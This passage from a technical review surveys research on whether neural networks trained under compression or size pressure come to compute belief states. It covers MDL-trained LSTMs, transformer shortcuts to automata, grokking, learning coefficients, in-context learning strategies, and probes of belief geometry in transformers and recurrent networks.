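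Standard training fails for another reason. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) built an LSTM (a common recurrent network with gates that control what its memory keeps) that counts the a's and b's exactly. They then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations. The best one learned from strings with up to 21 a's and made its first mistake at 73 a's. The table compares the lowest scores they found in a small region around each network.

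| | Exact counter | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | 372,000 | 420 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 2,480 | 163 |
| MDL score | 3,920 | 5,880 |
| Numbers of a's it handles | All | Up to 72 |

The exact counter has the better MDL score but almost 900 times the squared norm. An LSTM's gates are smooth switches that open or close almost completely only when their inputs are large, so with smaller weights the count picks up a small error at every step. The exact counter's large weights are mostly the same round number, so they take few bits to describe, while a small weight can take many bits if it has many decimal places. Musat's theorem avoids both problems because its networks have hard switches and fixed-precision weights.

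Better training might still reach exact solutions, so Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, started from exact networks and continued the search under different objectives. On six tasks, the MDL objective kept the exact network or replaced it with one whose description was about as short or shorter. Penalizing the size of the weights, or using no penalty, led to larger networks that did worse on test data. Gradient-based training also moved away from exact networks. In a task with one kind of bracket, the test loss started 0.8% above the optimum and rose to 4.4% above it with a penalty on squared weights and 5.0% with a penalty on absolute weights. The MDL objective is not differentiable, so they could not use it with gradient-based training. The tasks were small, and the gradient runs tried only one penalty strength.

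Even the MDL objective didn't always favour exact networks. For two kinds of brackets, an approximate network of 327 bits replaced an exact one of 579. The change added only about nine bits to the description of the training data, and the test loss ended 2% above the optimum.

These experiments show that selecting for short description length can produce step-by-step updating of a compact memory, but not that it produces beliefs, because the tasks have no noise. The history determines the count exactly, so a belief about the count would always be certain, and a plain counter does everything a filter could.

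### Shortcuts in transformers

A transformer can simulate a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads its input, without updating the state step by step. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu et al., 2022) shows theoretically that a few layers can replace a long sequence of updates, and in its experiments gradient-based training produced such shortcuts.

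The tiger problem's five-state controller shows how one kind of shortcut, an associative scan, works. Each noise corresponds to a table that gives the next memory state for each of the five current ones. The network combines neighbouring tables into one table for each pair of noises, then combines those into tables for four noises, and so on. Ten rounds are enough for 1,024 noises. The intermediate results are tables, such as the effect of noises 5 to 8 on every memory state, and not memory states. For some automata, the number of layers needn't grow with the length of the input.

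Exact belief updating has the same structure. Without the normalizing division, Bayes' rule multiplies the belief by a matrix that depends only on the latest action and observation, and a network can combine these matrices in pairs just as it combines tables. The correct belief may therefore appear in a transformer's last layer without any filter carrying it forward. The last layer's result can't feed back into the early layers at the next step, so the network recomputes the belief from its record of observations, which makes it more like the recorder than the filter. A transformer that writes out its reasoning can avoid this restriction by writing down its current estimate and reading it back.

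Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, later trained language models to work out the order of a set of objects after a sequence of swaps. The models consistently learned one of two shortcuts. One closely resembles the associative scan. The other first computes whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which is easy and rules out half of the possible orders (60 of 120 for five objects). It then uses a scan to choose among the rest.

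*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts such tasks into four levels. Variables receive a value only once in the easiest level and can receive new values in the second. In the third, called soluble, a new value can depend on the old one, subject to an algebraic restriction that the fourth level drops. None of the pretrained models tested, including leading commercial ones, solved the soluble level robustly. The tiger controller belongs to this level because it cycles through surpluses of 0, +1 and +2 when it receives only "left". The level also contains much harder automata, so the result doesn't show that the models would fail at the tiger problem. But it gives little reason to assume that training on large amounts of text produces reliable state tracking of any kind.

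### When a rule costs less than memorising

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma et al., 2023) offers an explanation of grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and does badly on new data, then much later begins to generalise. Varma and colleagues argue that the network contains one circuit that memorises and another that computes a general rule, and that weight decay favours the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that gives equally confident answers with a smaller parameter norm. The memorising circuit becomes less efficient with every example it has to store, while the general circuit's efficiency does not depend on the amount of data. Weight decay therefore favours the general circuit once the dataset exceeds some critical size.

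In a simplified version, memorising requires m units per example and the rule requires g units in total, so the two are equal at g/m examples. The same calculation can be done in bits for the tiger problem. A list of histories, each with twenty noises and an action, takes about 21.6 bits per history plus 340 bits of lookup code. For up to 90 histories, this is shorter than the model with a general solver, which takes 2,300 bits. But the five-state controller takes only 370 bits, so it is already shorter than a list of two histories. More data therefore makes the list longer, but doesn't favour the filter over the controller.

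Experiments on one-layer transformers confirmed several predictions of this account. A network that has learned the rule goes back to memorising if training continues on a dataset below the critical size. Its final accuracy on new data doesn't depend on the strength of the weight decay. When the dataset is near the critical size, a network may generalise only partly. Musat cites more recent work that describes grokking as a slow drift towards smaller weights among the settings that fit the training data.

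The results of Abudy and colleagues seem to contradict this, since penalties on weights led their networks away from the correct rule. But modular addition, a standard task in work on grokking, has a limited number of possible inputs, so an approximate rule can be right on all of them. A counter has to be right for every length, and even a small leak in the count eventually causes an error. Varma and colleagues also measure a circuit's efficiency by its norm, and the circuit with the lower norm may not be the one with the shorter program.

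### Parameter volume and trained policies

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) converts volume in parameter space into a description length using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. Describing a network to within an error of ε only requires specifying a region of parameter space in which the error stays below ε, and a larger region takes fewer bits to specify. As ε shrinks, the region's volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where the exponent λ is called the local learning coefficient.

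Suppose a network has only one weight, w. If the error is w², the region where the error is below ε = 0.0001 is 0.02 wide, and λ is 1/2. If the error is w⁴, the region is 0.2 wide and λ is 1/4, so the sender needs fewer digits to specify the weight. With n data points, the network's description in the best code has a length of about λ log n. Urdshals and colleagues estimated λ for models with up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models, and compared the estimates with how well several compression methods worked. Models with a larger λ were generally harder to compress.

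Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the theory to policies. They consider an idealised learner that assigns a probability to each setting of the weights and lowers it according to the estimated regret over n episodes. A group of similar settings with regret G then has a total cost of about

nG + λ log n,

and the learner concentrates on the group with the lowest cost. This is a two-part code for policies in which the price of regret rises with experience. A simple policy with more regret is favoured at first, and a complex policy with less regret takes over when

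n / log n = (difference in λ) / (difference in G).

In their experiment, a simulated mouse looked for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid, with the cheese in the top-left corner more often than anywhere else. Networks typically went through three stages during training. The mouse first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner and took the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. The average estimates of λ for these stages were 28, 126 and 329. Under the formula, the idealised learner would switch from the second policy to the third after about 20,000 episodes if their regret differed by 0.1, and after about 250,000 if it differed by 0.01. How closely ordinary training follows the idealised learner is an open question, but regret fell in sudden steps, and λ rose at the same moments.

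During the last stage, the estimate of λ slowly fell while the policy hardly changed. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, λ also depends on how the weights implement the policy. Parameter volume could therefore favour a filter over a recorder with the same behaviour, or the reverse. The mouse's network sees the whole grid and has no memory, so this experiment doesn't show which.

The theorem doesn't settle the matter for noisy problems either. It assumes no possible episode does better than the optimal return from its starting state, so an optimal policy must achieve that return every time. In the tiger problem, even an agent that follows the best policy opens the wrong door about 3% of the time. Elliott and colleagues expect that going much beyond this assumption will require new techniques.

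## Networks trained on few and on many environments

The counting tasks and the cheese grid involved little uncertainty, so a network could solve them without weighing evidence. In other experiments, the network has to infer something hidden that generates the data, so a belief is useful. Some researchers vary the number of hidden environments in training, while others look for beliefs in a network's activations. A direct test of the argument would also vary the pressure towards small size while holding performance fixed, but hardly any of these experiments do.

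### A threshold in the number of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression. Each sequence has a hidden list of eight coefficients and up to sixteen examples. In each example, the network receives eight random numbers, predicts their sum weighted by the coefficients, and then receives the true sum with noise added. The network's weights stay fixed during the sequence, so it has to infer the coefficients from the examples in its input.

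In training, the coefficients always came from a fixed set of lists, and each list counts as one task. Raventós and colleagues compared the networks with two Bayesian formulas. The first gives every training task the same prior probability and averages the tasks, weighting each by how well it fits the examples so far. This formula is optimal for the training tasks. The second is ridge regression, which is the Bayesian solution if the coefficients can be any numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and it is optimal for new tasks.

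With up to about 64 tasks, the networks behaved like the first formula and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks they moved towards ridge regression, although this made them slightly worse on the tasks they were trained on. More data per task moved the networks towards the first formula when the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, and towards ridge regression when it was above.

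A lack of storage doesn't obviously explain the switch, since the network had about 1.6 million weights and 32,768 tasks amount to only about 262,000 numbers. But pressure towards small size did affect the threshold. Stronger weight decay lowered it, and so did a smaller network, whose threshold lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Adding layers to the smaller network raised its threshold again.

Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because it differs from the Bayesian solution for the actual training tasks. But ridge regression is also Bayesian, with a wider prior.

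### Training as a trade between loss and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, generalised the two formulas and tried to predict which one a network would follow. Their "memorising predictor" is Bayesian with a prior over only the training tasks. Their "generalising predictor" is also Bayesian, but its prior covers the whole distribution those tasks came from.

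One of the three settings uses urns of coloured balls. The network sees a sequence of draws from one hidden urn and predicts each next ball. Suppose there are two colours and only two training urns, one 80% red and the other 30% red. After three red balls and one blue, the memorising predictor gives the first urn a probability of 0.84 and predicts red with probability 0.72. The generalising predictor adds one to the count of each colour and predicts red with probability (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) ≈ 0.67. If the draws came from a new urn that was half red, the generalising predictor's probability of red would approach the correct 50% over many draws. The memorising predictor's would approach 30%, because it would assign almost all its probability to the second urn.

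The other settings are linear regression and a classification task in which the network labels a noisy copy of an item from earlier in the sequence. In the classification task, the generalising predictor takes the label from similar items in the sequence. The memorising predictor does not use the sequence and instead identifies which stored training item the noisy copy came from.

Wurgaft and colleagues treat training itself as Bayesian inference about which predictor to use. After N training steps, the log odds in favour of memorising are

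η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β).

ΔL is the amount by which the generalising predictor's average loss on the training tasks exceeds the memorising predictor's. K_M and K_G are the description lengths of the memorising and generalising predictors. The first term is the evidence from training, and the exponent 1 − α allows for networks learning less from each example than an ideal Bayesian would. The second term is the prior preference for short descriptions. The network's output should be a mixture of the two predictors, with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on the memorising one. The weights are equal when η is zero, and the memorising predictor has 95% of the weight when η is 3.

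K is uncomputable, so they estimated it by compressing each predictor's code together with any data it needs, such as the list of training urns. Adding tasks therefore makes the memorising predictor longer but not the generalising one. They fitted only the constants α, β and γ to the networks' behaviour.

This model accounts for three patterns. With few tasks, the memorising predictor is short and takes over quickly. With a moderate number, the network generalises first and memorises later, once the evidence outweighs the difference in length. With many tasks, it goes on generalising for as long as anyone is likely to train it. The two predictors have equal weight when

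N = [ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

If α were 0.5, doubling the difference in complexity would quadruple the number of training steps needed. The formula also implies that the network may never switch if the two predictors have almost the same loss on the training tasks.

For each of 72 combinations of setting and network design, Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks on between 4 and 4,096 tasks. They fitted the model's constants to 80% of the pairs of task number and training time, and tested it on the remaining 20% as well. On average, the model explained 97% of the variance in the networks' regression predictions and agreed with 92% of their classifications. For the urns, the average rank correlation was 0.97.

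Wurgaft and colleagues had to adjust the model to fit the networks. Without the exponent β, it penalised complexity far more than the networks did. If β is 0.5, for example, and the two programs have 10,000 and 40,000 bits, their difference in the prior is 100 bits instead of 30,000. So these networks are biased toward short programs, but much less strongly than an ordinary universal prior is. In three classification conditions, the generalising predictor's code length also had to be multiplied by five, because copying a label seemed to be harder for the network than the length of the compressed code implied. With a constant learning rate, some networks stopped short of full memorisation, which the model doesn't predict.

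Raventós and colleagues concluded that above the threshold, further training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this, because they measured the distance to both ridge regression and the memorising predictor and found that such networks were approaching both, and the memorising predictor faster. The threshold may therefore depend on how long training lasts.

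### Memorising tasks is not memorising histories

Both predictors in these experiments compute a posterior from the sequence or the current item, and they differ in which possibilities they consider. The shift from one to the other as environments are added is therefore not a shift from a table to a belief filter. A table of histories would be far larger than either predictor. With eight types of ball, a table for the last prediction in a sequence of 128 would need 8¹²⁷ rows, or about 5 × 10¹¹⁴. No network in these experiments could have stored it, so they don't show how a table would have fared against a filter.

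The experiments show how compression affects the prior. When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the layers that process each position, the fitted penalty on complexity fell and the networks memorised more. Raventós and colleagues found consistent effects of weight decay and network size. Stronger pressure towards small size favours a general rule for producing environments over a list of the environments seen in training. This supports a claim about what compact agents have beliefs about, but only on the assumption that they behave like Bayesians.

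Both studies also compare only outputs. A log-keeping recorder would make the same predictions as a filter and fit the model equally well. A program that keeps counts and adds one to each would do the same in the urn setting. The results therefore can't show that a network computes a belief in any of the four senses, which all concern an agent's memory.

### Belief geometry in transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict sequences from hidden Markov processes and examined the networks' internal activations. These processes are like POMDPs without actions or rewards. The main one has three hidden states and three symbols, with a different symbol most likely in each state. A belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. The beliefs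 that follow from all possible sequences form a fractal in the triangle.

Shai and colleagues recorded the 64 numbers in the network's last layer after every sequence and used linear regression to map them to the correct beliefs. The mapped points reproduced the fractal. The error was about the same when they fitted the map on 20% of the sequences and tested it on the other 80%. When they paired the sequences with the wrong beliefs, the regression sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so a flexible fit does not explain the result. The pattern also emerged gradually during training.

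Shai and colleagues used another process to test whether the network keeps more information than it needs to predict the next symbol. This process has 36 possible beliefs, many of which imply the same probabilities for the next symbol and differ only about later ones. Distances between the correct beliefs explained 95% of the variance in the distances between the network's decoded points, while next-symbol probabilities explained 31%. The beliefs could be decoded for this process only by combining the activations of all the layers.

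This is good evidence for sense 1, that the belief is recoverable, even with a very simple decoder. A hand-built transformer predicts the 36-belief process perfectly without a linear pattern, so the pattern isn't inevitable. The regression doesn't test whether sequences with the same belief produce the same activations, which sense 2 requires. Shai and colleagues say they did not directly test whether the network performs Bayesian updates, and they did not overwrite the activations to test sense 4.

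They also did not vary the size of the network or any penalty on its weights. Their explanation depends only on performance. To predict as well as possible, a network has to distinguish any two pasts that imply different futures, whether or not its memory is small. They note that for board games or natural language, the full belief would have more dimensions than the network has room for, so the network would have to compress it, and they leave open what it would discard.

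Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer arrives at these beliefs. Its attention mechanism, which combines information from earlier positions, starts from the long-run probabilities of the hidden states. For each symbol in the sequence, it adds the change that symbol alone would make to the probabilities of the present state. A later part of the network then transforms the total into the correct belief.

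In one of their processes, the hidden state stays the same with probability 70% and otherwise moves to one of the other two. The resulting state produces its own symbol 60% of the time and each of the others 20%. For runs of a single state's symbol, the table compares the correct probability of that state with the sum of separate corrections.

| Symbols in a row | Correct belief | Sum of separate corrections |
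|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| 3 | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| Very many | 0.818 | 0.926 |

The sum overshoots because it doesn't account for the information already in the earlier symbols. The theory predicts that a symbol's influence falls to 55% of its previous value with each further step, and the trained network's attention weights closely followed this pattern.

Like the recorder, the transformer therefore uses the whole record, so the belief in its last layer does not satisfy sense 3 even when it is perfectly accurate.

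Piotrowski and colleagues varied capacity by comparing networks with one and two attention heads. If the hidden state usually changes at each step, the influence of a symbol has to alternate between positive and negative, which a single head can't do because its attention weights are never negative. Networks with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse, and a second head fixed both problems. Since prediction accuracy changed along with the beliefs, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of compression from the effect of accuracy.

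### Beliefs in recurrent networks

A recurrent network's activations are a memory state in the full sense. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained such networks to act in POMDPs by learning the value of each action. They then estimated the mutual information between memory and belief, which is the number of bits that one reveals about the other.

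In one task, the agent sees a sign at the start of a corridor that shows which way to turn at a later junction, and has to remember the sign until then. With a corridor of length 50, the belief has an entropy of 6.67 bits, and the best agents' memories contained about 6.5 bits of information about it. No agent with less than 5 bits achieved the highest return. Across five types of recurrent network, agents with more information about the belief generally achieved higher returns. The correlation was 0.82 in this task and between 0.53 and 0.60 in a longer corridor, a corridor with random movements and two versions of a mountain walk.

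An agent needs to remember only one bit to act perfectly in the corridor: which sign it saw. The networks kept far more information because they were trained to predict values, and the value of an action depends on how far away the treasure is. The learning objective can therefore make an agent's memory more belief-like than it needs to be for the agent to act well.

Lambrechts and colleagues also added hidden variables that had no effect on the reward. During training, the memory's information about the relevant variables rose and its information about the irrelevant ones fell. In the corridor, both trends continued long after the agent had begun to act optimally. This might be because training favours simpler memories, but the experiments varied the type of network, the task and the amount of training, not any pressure towards simplicity.

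High mutual information establishes sense 1 at most, since a complete log of observations would have equally high mutual information. In the corridor without random movements, the correct belief is always certain, so that task tests whether an agent knows where it is, but not how it handles uncertainty.

Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, come closer to testing compression. They trained recurrent networks on simulated versions of tasks for mice. In these tasks, a drop of liquid arrives 1.2 to 2.8 seconds after an odour, but in one of them 10% of the drops never come. In that task, the longer the mouse waits, the less likely it is that a drop is coming. The probability starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.45/0.55 ≈ 0.82 by the time half of the drops that do come would have arrived. The networks took no actions and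 learned only to predict future reward.

After training, a linear map from 50 memory units explained 67% of the variance in the correct beliefs in this task, compared with 41% before. In a task where every drop arrived, the figures were 61% and 38%. These are averages over twelve networks per task. Some untrained networks could also support accurate reward predictions, but only the trained ones had memories that changed over time in the way beliefs do. These results give some support to sense 3 as well as sense 1, but the match is far from exact, since about a third of the variance is unexplained. The tests don't settle whether sense 4 holds, because they compare activity with beliefs and don't overwrite the memory.

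Hennig and colleagues then varied the number of memory units. Smaller networks predicted reward about as well as larger ones, but their memories were less belief-like. This result goes against the argument from compactness. The expected reward is a single number, and a small network can track it without keeping the whole belief, as the earlier examples with coarser summaries suggest.

The measurement method may account for some of this effect. A linear map from five units can't reproduce beliefs that vary in 25 dimensions, whatever the network has learned. Also, the number of units measures memory and is only loosely related to program length. Even so, the experiment provides no evidence that giving a network fewer units makes it compute the full belief.

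### Agents that write down their beliefs

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) studies language-model agents that write down at each turn which answers are still possible and then either commit to an answer or gather more evidence.

On turns where the agent without special training stated a single answer while several were still possible, it committed to an answer 72% to 99% of the time, depending on the task. In one group of tasks, 38% to 72% of its premature answers followed such an overconfident statement. In another group, most of its premature answers came when its statement still listed several possibilities. So these agents can answer too early because they act on a wrong belief, but they can also do so after writing down their uncertainty.

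The wrong statements fail sense 1, and an answer that contradicts a correct statement is evidence against sense 4. But the written statement need not match anything in the agent's activations, so these results don't rule out a better belief inside the network. They concern how agents use their stated beliefs, and they compare training methods rather than agents under more or less pressure to be compact.

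### Good prediction without the expected world model

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether good predictors use the state of the world when they learn something new. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine what happens next, so a network that had learned this state should easily learn functions of it.

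After further training on small datasets of functions of the state, the network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. Vafa and colleagues also trained it to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. The search produced a different, meaningless law for each of five sets of solar systems, but it recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true state.

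One possible reason is that the task didn't require all of the state. A planet's orbit depends very little on its own mass, whereas the force on it is proportional to that mass. A network trained only to predict orbits could therefore do well without inferring the masses of planets. This can't be the whole explanation, because the network also failed to generalise from functions that involved positions and velocities.

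In a simpler experiment, an agent moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of up to five positions. Vafa and colleagues gave each position a random label, trained the networks on a few labelled sequences and tested them on others. One score measures whether a network gives the same label to sequences that end in the same position, and the other measures whether it treats sequences that end in different positions differently. A perfect score is 1 on both. The table gives the five-position results for networks that had first learned to predict moves and for networks that started from random weights.

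| Network | Same position: random start | Same position: pretrained | Different positions: random start | Different positions: pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Simple recurrent network | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Mamba | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Transformer | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The top prediction of every pretrained network was always a legal move, but this is a weak test because staying put is legal everywhere. The two scores are stricter tests. A low "same position" score resembles a failure of sense 2, since the network distinguishes histories that it should treat as the same.

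After pretraining, the four networks that have to compress the sequence into a memory of fixed size did better than the transformer, which can look back at the whole sequence. This fits the idea that limited memory encourages networks to merge equivalent histories. But the architectures differ in many other ways, and Vafa and colleagues did not vary memory size within one architecture. The pattern also didn't extend to Othello, where the transformer had the highest score for giving the same answer to identical boards, although its score of about 0.70 was no higher than that of a transformer with a random start.

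In Othello, the networks tended to merge different boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. In the 36-belief process, the network of Shai and colleagues kept apart beliefs with the same next-symbol probabilities. The two tests measure different things, so these results need not conflict. A linear decoder can find information that has little influence on how the network generalises. Earlier work cited by Shai and colleagues decoded Othello boards from a transformer's activations, so a network may meet sense 1 for a state of the world and still make little use of that state when it learns a new task.
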